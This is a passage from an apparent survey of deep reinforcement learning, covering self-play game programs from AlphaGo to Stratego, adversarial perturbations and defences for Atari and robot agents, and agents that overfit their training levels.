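Each round tends to improve the policy because the search looks ahead and usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. Once the network has learned to propose those moves immediately, the next search starts with better candidates and can spend its 800 visits looking deeper instead of finding the same moves again. The game outcomes tie the value estimates to the actual rules, so the network isn't trained only on its own guesses.

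Training on search results does not guarantee improvement in every position. If the search repeats one of the network's errors, training will reinforce it. Game results can correct the error, but only if self-play reaches positions where it loses games. Tesauro predicted this problem for games without dice, and AlphaZero includes a version of his remedy. During training, it adds random noise to the network's proposals for the current move, then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

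### From Lee Sedol to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, an earlier program that still relied on human games, made this approach famous. DeepMind first trained it to imitate strong players, using about 30 million moves from an internet Go server, and then had it play against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee had won 18 international titles and had expected to win easily.

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was one that few professionals would have considered. Lee took unusually long to reply, and commentators later praised the move as creative. Other moves looked like mistakes because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points.

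Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move of his own, move 78. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79 but that its estimate of its chances of winning did not drop until around move 87. In 2017, a stronger version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. Lee retired in 2019 and called artificial intelligence "an entity that cannot be defeated".

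AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without any human games. AlphaZero then used a simpler version of the method to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a separate network for each game.

| Program | Training | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | Lee Sedol | 4 | – | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million self-play games | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
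| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million self-play games | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million self-play games | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million self-play games | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero trained for 9 hours on chess, 12 on shogi and 34 on Go, then played against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs in chess and shogi. The training times understate the computing involved, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games and another 64 to train the network. In its matches, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

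Chess programmers reasonably objected that the match against AlphaZero handicapped Stockfish, which had little memory and a fixed minute for every move. But the result largely held up when DeepMind later played 1,000 games under conditions closer to a tournament. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Silver and colleagues also started matches from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from all of them. This was a broader test than ordinary games, because AlphaZero could not choose the opening. It was still only a mild test of unfamiliar situations, because AlphaZero had discovered all 12 openings in self-play and played each often.

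### MuZero learns the rules it needs

AlphaZero needs the exact rules of a game to search, and outside board games an agent rarely has such a perfect model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removes this requirement by learning a model of its environment and using that model to search.

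MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For any action it considers, one part of the network predicts the next hidden state and the reward, and another part predicts a policy and a value. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five real steps. The hidden state only has to contain what helps predict rewards, values and good actions, so it does not have to describe the screen or the board.

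MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 2,041% on the human scale, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best agent, which did not search. It beat R2D2 in 42 of the games.

Experiments with MuZero also gave evidence about why the loop works. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited the search to a single visit in Atari, the fully trained program still played well, so the network had probably learned much of what the search had found. When they replaced MuZero's training target with a Q-learning target on Ms. Pac-Man and removed the search, the agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

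In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 10 seconds of thinking per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the improvement stopped at around 100 visits, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate. Results also varied between training runs. The supplement to the journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, gives scores for ten runs on each of five games. For Ms. Pac-Man, the average was about 210,000, with a standard deviation of 15,500. For Q\*bert, the average was about 237,000, with a standard deviation of 193,000, so a single run is a very poor predictor of the next one's score.

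### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI tried to get similar results without search. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which plays a video game where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A 45-minute game involves about 20,000 decisions, each with thousands of possible actions, and a team sees only the part of the map near its own units.

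Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes, and the network learned through self-play using PPO. It played against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%. Because a win or loss comes so late, the agent also received rewards for actions such as collecting resources and killing enemy heroes. Training took 180 days spread over ten months, with as many as 1,536 graphics processors updating the network.

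In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a restricted version of the game. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, certain items were unavailable, and hand-written scripts decided what OpenAI Five bought.

Two games are too few to show much about how an agent copes with unusual opponents, so OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, but it still won 99% of the rest. The 42 losses came from 29 teams, so some teams won more than once.

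OpenAI also trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings, using about a fifth as much computing power as the first. By the end of training, it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, the agent that had defeated the world champions. OpenAI Five was therefore far from perfect play, even though no human team could reliably beat it.

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies, first from human games and then in a league where some agents trained specifically to beat others. In December 2018, it won all ten games against two professionals, although one of them beat a modified version in a live game the following month. By October 2019, after 44 days of league training, a version with stricter limits on its speed and view of the map ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server. It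 had reached Grandmaster, the game's top tier, but had not shown that it could beat the world's best players.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Self-play can also produce behaviour that the designers did not specify. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders, and using the objects earned no reward.

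The hiders first learned to run away, then to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers responded by pushing ramps against the walls and climbing over them, so the hiders learned to take the ramps away before the seekers could move. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the designers had not realised their simulated physics allowed. The hiders eventually locked all the boxes in place.

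Baker and colleagues counted six such phases. Each team's progress made the task harder for the other, so the agents created their own sequence of lessons. Much of the appeal of self-play is that designers don't have to invent opponents of the right difficulty at every stage.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses examples like these to argue that reward training can discover new knowledge instead of repeating what is in its data. One of its cases is Libratus, a program that beat champion poker players in 2017 with very large bets that were not part of expert play at the time. Move 37 and TD-Gammon's openings support the same conclusion, though a program that finds original strategies is not necessarily robust.

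### From simulation to a real drone

The strongest result in the physical world came in 2023, when researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel described Swift, a small racing drone. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a course of gates. It also set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human time.

The researchers trained Swift's policy with PPO in a simulator, rewarding it for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view of the camera. They then flew the real drone, measured how its motion and sensors differed from the simulation, used the measurements to make the simulator more realistic, and continued training. This reduced the distribution shift, but only for one drone on one course.

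Swift lost some of its races because of collisions. A human pilot can often keep flying after a crash, but the drone had not been trained to recover from one. Its vision system also relied on the course looking as it did when the researchers collected their data, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

### Stratego and games with hidden information

AlphaZero's search requires the exact position, so it does not work directly in games where players hide information. In Stratego, for example, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. A player who always or never bluffs is predictable, so the value of a bluff depends on how often the player uses it.

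This can make self-play cycle through strategies without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the current agent always plays rock, training against it produces an agent that always plays paper. The new agent beats the old one every time, but it is no harder to exploit, because an opponent can play scissors. Playing against older versions, as OpenAI Five did, makes such cycles less likely.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) solved much of this problem in Stratego. Their program, Ataraxos, starts training with large updates and a strong pull towards random play. Both shrink as training continues, which keeps the policy from swinging between extremes. PPO's ratio clipping is still one of the limits on each update. During a game, a second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos then plays out each candidate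 move against many such guesses and uses the results to adjust its policy for that turn.

Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, trained on 163 million games in a week, for a few thousand dollars. An earlier industrial attempt used about 500 times as much computing power but did not reach the level of the best humans. Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

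This match was a better test of robustness than most earlier ones. It lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to prepare between games, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. The organisers chose 20 games partly to give him a chance to find weaknesses, and paid him extra for each win or draw. He did not find a weakness he could exploit repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won 2.

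However, self-play alone did not always make a program hard to exploit. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the pull towards randomness too quickly, their program improved fast at first, but its play became too predictable and it often ended up easy to exploit.

The computing power needed for such results continues to fall. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning or losing. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, but lost more than a quarter of its games against them.

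### Why self-play seemed to promise robustness

Some theory supports the idea that self-play removes weaknesses. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. If both copies of an agent play such a strategy, neither can gain by changing. Self-play that reached this point would produce an agent with no weakness that an opponent could exploit.

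The results from Go to Dota 2 made it plausible that large systems were getting close to having no exploitable weaknesses. They had beaten specialists with very different styles, and their opponents in training had become far stronger than any human. OpenAI Five trained against copies of itself, so a trick that worked on it would also have worked on the copies, and it seemed that training should have found and removed the weakness.

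The theory requires a strategy that no possible change would improve, but training may not find one, because self-play tests only the changes that the agent happens to try. Copies of an agent also share its blind spots, as Tesauro had warned.

Matches against champions do not fill this gap well either. Lee had five games and OG had two, and both were trying to win with the best play they knew rather than searching for something the program could not handle. Niemeijer had 20 games to search for such a weakness, while a second computer program could have had millions.

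## Small changes to what an agent sees or can do (from 2017)

Someone with a copy of a game program's neural network can look for weaknesses by calculating how each part of the input affects the output. This is much faster than playing whole games against the program, as a human champion has to. In 2017, three research groups used such calculations to make Atari agents fail by changing the screen images, often too slightly for a person to notice. The games themselves were the same as in training.

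A small change to what an agent sees is usually called an observation perturbation. Later researchers used these perturbations to test defences. In 2026, one study removed some of the agent's legal actions instead, without changing its observations.

### How invisible changes add up

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which researchers had already used to fool image classifiers. It moves every input number by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), in whichever direction does more harm:

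x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J)

Here x is the true observation and x′ is the altered one. J is a loss that grows as the agent's preferred action becomes less likely. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, gives the effect of each input on J, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that effect, +1 or −1. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the network's parameters instead of the observation.

DQN's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, each a brightness between 0 and 1. Suppose the lead of the best action over its rival is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attack changes each number by ε = 0.004, about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. It darkens pixels with a positive weight and brightens those with a negative one, so each change cuts the lead by 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.00004. Together, the changes cut it by 28,224 × 0.00004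 ≈ 1.13. If the lead was 1, the agent now picks the wrong action.

Random noise of the same size moves each pixel up or down with equal probability, so most of the changes cancel out. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which is 168 here, so the score shifts by about 168 × 0.00004 = 0.007. The attack shifts the score 168 times as far, even though it changes no pixel by more than the noise does. An image with four times as many pixels would double that ratio.

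Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explain that FGSM still works because a network often behaves like a weighted sum over surprisingly large regions of its input.

### Attacks on four Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and two policy-gradient methods, A3C and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO). For each game and method, they trained five agents from different random starting points and attacked up to three of the best.

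In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. This change is a quarter of a brightness step, so saving the altered screen as an ordinary image would erase it. Agents trained with all three methods were vulnerable, although DQN agents tended to lose more.

The researchers also tried concentrating the change in a few pixels. With ε at 0.001, the total change allowed was enough to turn about 28 black pixels white. These changes were visible but usually hurt the agent's performance the most. In one Pong example, the calculated change added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point.

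An attacker doesn't always need access to the victim's network. Huang and colleagues calculated perturbations for one agent and used them against another trained separately on the same game. The attack was weaker when the two agents had started training from different points, and weaker still when they had been trained with different methods, but in most games it still lowered the score considerably. The version that changed only a few pixels lost very little of its effect when transferred. Separately trained agents therefore seem to share many of these weaknesses, so retraining with a new seed would be a poor defence.

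### Noise, retraining and timing

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) also found that a calculated attack could harm an agent with much smaller changes than random noise could. In tests on an A3C agent playing Pong, random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference, while noise of up to 0.05 badly hurt the agent's performance. The calculated attack, FGSM, succeeded at 0.001.

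Kos and Song then continued training the agent on altered frames. It learned to withstand FGSM, even with perturbations larger than those used in retraining, and training on strong enough random noise also helped. To compare the agent before and after retraining, they gradually altered a single frame in two directions and plotted the action the agent chose at each point. The original agent's plot was a patchwork in which small steps could switch the action, and after retraining it looked even more broken up. Many nearby inputs still changed the retrained agent's action, and Kos and Song warned that slower, more thorough attacks might find them.

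They also found that the harm depended on timing. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 times in a game, did little harm, but altering about 120 frames did much more harm when they chose moments at which the agent's value function predicted a reward soon.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues used a different signal to decide when to attack. At each step, they subtracted the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one, and attacked only if the difference exceeded a threshold. In Pong, the agent has little preference while the ball is far away, because a wrong move then does no harm. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, the agent strongly prefers one direction, and a single wrong move loses the point. Across five Atari games, this attack reduced the score as much as attacking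 every step, with only a quarter as many perturbations.

Lin and colleagues could also steer an agent to a situation they chose. A second network predicted what the screen would look like after various sequences of actions, and a search picked the sequence that ended closest to that situation. They altered the next frame so that the agent would take the first action in the sequence, looked at the result, and planned again. The agent reached the target more than 70% of the time.

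### Why small errors grow

An image classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect its answers on others, so an attack that turns correct answers into wrong ones on 2% of images lowers its accuracy by two percentage points. But if an agent has to take 100 steps, any wrong step ruins the task, and an attack gives each step a 2% chance of being wrong, the agent fails about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

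Most tasks allow some recovery from a wrong action. But each action helps determine what the agent observes next, so a wrong one can lead to situations the agent rarely encountered in training. It is then likely to choose badly even if the attack has stopped, and each bad choice can take it further from the situations it was trained on.

How much harm an error does also depends on where it happens. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover if it loses nearly all its sight for a moment in open country, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible.

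There is a mathematical limit on the total damage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved that the most an attacker can take from an agent's return is:

loss ≤ 2 × [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × R × D

R is the size of the largest possible reward. D is the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state. For example, a change from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 is a shift of 0.3.

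Suppose R is 1 and D is 0.01, a shift of one percentage point. The limit is 0.02 when the discount factor γ is 0, 1.82 when γ is 0.9, and about 198 when γ is 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the return can only lie between −100 and 100. The guarantee is therefore useful over short horizons but rules out almost nothing over long ones. A real attack may do much less damage than the limit allows.

### Training against bad observations

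Zhang and colleagues derived this limit as part of a general description of the problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an adversary to the usual states, actions and rewards. The adversary may show the agent any state from a permitted set of states similar to the true one, but what happens next still depends on the true state. In one of their examples, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

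The adversary changes which policies are good. In a toy problem with three states, it can always make the current state look like one that calls for the other action. The policy that would be best without an adversary then always chooses the wrong action and earns nothing, while an agent that acts at random still earns something. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no best policy, because protecting the agent in one state can make it more vulnerable in another.

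Their practical defence adds a penalty to the training objective. For each state the agent visits, training searches for the permitted perturbation that most changes the action probabilities and penalises the size of that change. This makes the agent behave more similarly when observations are similar. The penalty works with DQN, PPO and other methods, and it made agents considerably more robust in tests on ten environments.

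Zhang and colleagues tested it with stronger attacks than FGSM, including two of their own. One searches for the perturbation that changes the agent's action most. The other makes its own estimate of the value of actions, because the value function from the agent's training can be a poor guide to the agent's weaknesses. They report that just adding altered frames to the training data often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. An earlier attempt to do this on Pong had raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5, when a perfect score is 21.

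Smoothing can in principle make a policy worse. If a ball just above the paddle and a ball just below it require opposite moves, a policy that treats the two alike will get at least one of them wrong. Searching for the worst perturbation also adds computation to every training update. In several of the environments, however, the smoother agents scored better even without an attack, so the penalty may also remove some sensitivity to irrelevant details.

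A penalty on each separate state does not account for the attacker's ability to plan. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that an agent with altered observations behaves exactly like an agent with a different policy. Bringing about the worst such policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are perturbations and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this for defence by alternating between training a perturber against the agent and training the agent against the perturber. A learned perturber can cause a harmless-looking error in order to put the agent in a worse position later, which FGSM cannot do.

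An attacker that is too strong can spoil the training, because an agent that fails whatever it does can't learn from the reward which actions were better. An agent can also become too cautious. Schott and colleagues show that in a small grid world, an agent that prepares for the worst case never goes to the goal.

Their solution is to adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. A setting, α, determines how much reward the agent must still be able to earn. If an agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, an α of 0.6 allows only attacks that still let it earn at least 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68. In the bridge example, the attack would be strong in the open and weak on the bridge.

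They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but worse at others. Varying the strength at random gave broader protection, and the adaptive method with α at 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. The results are encouraging, but the main experiments cover only one task, with three training runs per setting.

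### Defences that filter the input

Other defences filter the agent's observations without changing the trained agent. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compared such filters in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, over 115,200 test episodes. The tasks were LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, and a motorway driving simulation. The attacks included FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

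The table gives some of the results, averaged over several attack strengths. A score of 1 means the agent performed as well as it did with no attack or defence. SAC is a training method for continuous actions such as steering.

| Agent, task and attack | No defence | Averaging recent observations | Rounding the inputs | Replacing suspicious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, LunarLander, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
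| SAC, LunarLander, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| SAC, motorway, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence on LunarLander, but it nearly halved the score of a motorway agent that the attack had not harmed. The detector, which replaced suspicious observations with older ones, did more damage than any of the attacks. Agents need accurate, up-to-date information, and a filter that removes a perturbation can easily remove some of that information too.

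Some high scores in this benchmark are weak evidence of robustness. PPO scored above 1 under attack on LunarLander. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to a poorly trained agent that random disturbances sometimes helped. On the motorway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, perhaps because its actions hardly depended on the details of what it observed.

RoAd-RL also gives its attacks access to the agent but not to the filter, and an attacker who knows about the filter can plan for it. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on four versions of Dreamer, an agent that, like MuZero, learns a model of its environment. Without an attack, the four agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts at ten robot-arm tasks. Filters that compressed the images or smoothed out isolated pixels restored part of the performance lost to attacks, but much of that benefit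 disappeared when the attacker included the filter in the gradient calculation.

In 60 of 80 pairings of agent and task, the most damaging attack either lowered the agent's estimate of how well it would do or made its choice of action more random.

*ARB4WM* also gives some of the best evidence on how errors persist. The table shows results for an attack that makes the agent's observations conflict with its own predictions. Scores are averaged over the four agents, four movement tasks and several attack strengths, and the maximum score is 1.

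| Frames attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.55 |
| First half of the episode | 0.73 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.80 |
| Every second frame | 0.78 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.94 |
| All, with random noise instead | 0.89 |

An attack on the first half did more harm than an equally long attack on the second half, so some of the damage continued after the attack stopped. The paper attributes this to errors that stay in the agent's memory. But a simulated robot that has fallen over would keep scoring badly even if its memory were accurate, so memory may not be the whole explanation. The results for every fourth frame suggest that the agent can often recover after a few clean observations in a row.

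### Image classifiers trained by reward

Atari agents and image classifiers both use neural networks, so it is hard to tell from these attacks what reward training itself contributes. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) compared reward training with standard training by teaching identical networks to recognise small photographs. Some networks learned from the correct labels, while others guessed a label and received a reward of 1 if it was right. The researchers also repeated both kinds of training with adversarial examples added.

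The table shows the percentage of photographs that each network still classified correctly. The results for the PGD attack and the stronger gradient attack come from separate tests, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Attack | Labels | Reward | Labels, with adversarial training | Reward, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
| PGD | 5.0 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
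| Stronger gradient attack | 15.4 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| Random search, no gradient | 11.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Images made to fool the label-trained network | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |

The reward-trained network's large apparent advantage against PGD almost disappears under attacks that adapt their steps better, do without the gradient, or reuse perturbations made for the label-trained network. PGD had failed to find inputs that fool the reward-trained network, even though they existed.

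To explain why the PGD attack made little progress against the reward-trained network, Zou and colleagues measured how similar its successive steps were in direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was about 0.8 in the label-trained network. In the reward-trained network it was low or even negative, at around −0.2, so the attack kept changing course. The gradients there were also much smaller. Reward training alone made the gradient harder to follow rather than making the network robust.

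The combination with adversarial training is more promising, because it kept its lead under every attack in the table. But the best network still misclassified almost two thirds of the photographs under the stronger attack. The reward-trained networks also went through the training data 2,000 times, compared with 100 for the others, so longer training might account for part of the difference. Classifying a photograph is also a single decision, so none of these tests involves the compounding errors that make agents vulnerable.

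### Taking away legal actions

An attacker can also restrict an agent's actions without changing its observations. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained a second program to remove some of an agent's legal actions in two-player games, always leaving at least one. The agents had learned by self-play with every legal action available.

Most of the tests used versions of Leduc poker, a small game that researchers often use for experiments. The largest had 40 cards and 5,531 situations in which the victim had to choose an action. In that version, a DQN agent lost 0.09 a hand with all its actions available and 0.63 when the program removed actions at random. It lost 3.00 a hand when a neural network had learned which actions to remove.

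Much of the difference comes from the situation in which the agent loses an action. The expected loss in reward is roughly the chance of reaching that situation times the drop in value from the best action to the one that remains. If a situation comes up in 20% of hands and the agent gets −2 instead of 1, it loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 a hand on average. In a small pursuit game on a grid, permanently removing the "up" action made no difference, because the agent found another route. Removing whichever action mattered most at each point lowered its average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

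Further training under the restrictions did not restore a poker agent's results, which isn't surprising because practice cannot replace a missing option. A skilled person who could not fold hopeless hands would also lose money, so part of the loss comes from the restrictions themselves and not from brittleness in the sense used here. Comparing the agent's results with the best possible play under the same restrictions would show how much of the loss is due to each.

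Kujur calls the attacker "intentionally strong" because it controls the game and can see the victim's private cards. In the standard version of Leduc, an attacker that saw only public information still lowered the agent's result to −1.71 a hand, compared with −0.98 when actions were removed at random. Robots and software agents can also lose actions without an attacker, for example when a motor fails or an online service shuts down, but such failures rarely happen at the worst possible moment.

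### Who can edit an agent's input?

The standing objection to research on observation perturbations is that few attackers could make them. Someone who can rewrite a robot's camera feed many times a second could probably take over its motors instead. The smallest perturbations that worked on Atari would be lost if the altered frame were saved as an image, let alone if it were printed on a sign and photographed from a moving car.

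Huang and colleagues suggested that an attacker could paint marks on a road to mislead a self-driving car, and Lin and colleagues suggested something similar with traffic signs. The idea is plausible because other researchers had already fooled image classifiers with physical objects, but both groups tested their agents only on Atari games. The transfer results show that an attacker may not need a copy of the agent. The attacker would still need a way to alter what the agent sees, and *ARB4WM* concedes that altering every frame may be unrealistic.

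The research is useful even if nobody ever carries out such an attack. If a position sensor can be wrong by up to a metre, as in the GPS example, a designer needs to know what the worst error of that size would do. The attacks are a better guide to how bad a failure could be than to how often one will occur. The objection is also much weaker in games, where an opponent can change what an agent sees by making unusual legal moves.

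## Agents that learn the training levels instead of the task (from 2017)

Trained agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Around the time of the first attacks on Atari agents, other researchers began making small changes to the games themselves, such as moving a paddle up by a few pixels or starting the player in a different place. People who know a game easily cope with such changes, but the agents' scores often collapsed. The agents had learned the details of their training games, and much less about the task than one would guess from their original scores.

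### Breakout with the paddle moved

Breakout had been one of DQN's best games. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on standard Breakout with A3C, a policy-gradient method, then tested them without further training on versions with the same physics but a different layout. One version had the paddle a few pixels higher, and another had a wall in the middle of the screen. In a third, the target bricks reappeared in a new place after every hit. The fourth had no bricks, and the agent had to keep three balls in the air.

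The researchers compared A3C with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan. The table gives the average score per game. Some A3C agents received information about the objects on the screen as well as the image.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not measured | not measured | 36.3 |
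| Paddle moved up | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The A3C agents trained on only 200,000 frames, far fewer than DQN did. There is also no score for the standard game, so A3C may have played that poorly too.

Another test partly addresses this objection, because both programs trained until they stopped improving. Hitting a brick earned a point if it was one of six colours and lost a point if it was one of two others. The bad bricks were placed randomly during training but filled one half of the wall in the test, so a player who understood the colours would aim at the other half. The Schema Network averaged 5.8, while A3C averaged −3.8 from the image alone and about 1.6 with object information. Kansky and colleagues report that A3C showed no preference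 for the good half.

### Amidar with one line filled in

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues tested a fully trained agent, an improved version of DQN, on the Atari game Amidar. The player earns points by travelling along each line of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The researchers built a copy of the game that let them change one thing at a time before play began.

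In one example, filling in a single line in advance put the player slightly closer to finishing the board but cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten. The worst results came from filling in one to four lines or moving the player's starting position. The agent then mostly stood still and often lost without completing any lines.

These versions were not much harder to play. Agents trained on them reached 77% of the original agent's usual score with lines filled in and 90% with random starting positions. The researchers had not searched for the most harmful changes, as an attacker would. The original agent's value function overestimated its return in the altered games, so its estimates did not show that the agent was playing badly.

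Researchers had missed the problem because they usually tested agents in the same game they had trained on. An Atari game always starts in much the same way, and the same actions produce the same results, so an agent can score as well by memorising a good route as by understanding the game. Witty and colleagues call testing in the same game the weakest test of generalisation, because it covers only the situations an agent reaches by following its own policy. Forcing the agent to take random actions moves it off its route, but usually not far. The agent could never have reached a board with one line already filled in during its training.

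### How many levels an agent needs

In supervised learning, researchers test a program on examples it did not train on. Doing the same for a game requires a large supply of levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left, avoids pits, saws and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a practically unlimited number of them.

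The OpenAI researchers trained each agent with PPO for 256 million steps on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested it on new levels from the same generator. Another agent trained on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in total. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with the small network from DQN and by agents with a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
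|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

When trained on 100 levels, both agents solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of the new levels, which were no harder on average. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so these agents had at least 2,500 attempts at each training level. That was plenty to learn what works in each one without learning to play in general.

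Agents needed even more training levels to handle new mazes. An agent trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap was still 12 percentage points at 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at 128,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. The researchers found strong overfitting in almost every game when the training set was small, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. The researchers think this is because a larger set includes more easy levels that teach skills useful in the hard ones.

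The researchers also imitated the way agents train on Atari games. Each episode began on the same first level and continued through the same sequence until the agent failed. In most of the games, the agents learned to complete the first several levels. When they were tested on levels in random order, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

People don't need thousands of levels to learn a game like CoinRun, but they already know about gravity, ledges and enemies, while an agent starts with random parameters. Some of the gap therefore comes from prior knowledge rather than from how people and agents learn.

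### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

Training in many situations does not help if they all contain the same misleading clue. In Atari's Pong, a simple program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In 2024, Quentin Delfosse and colleagues in Darmstadt found that trained Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle and played badly once the researchers hid it.

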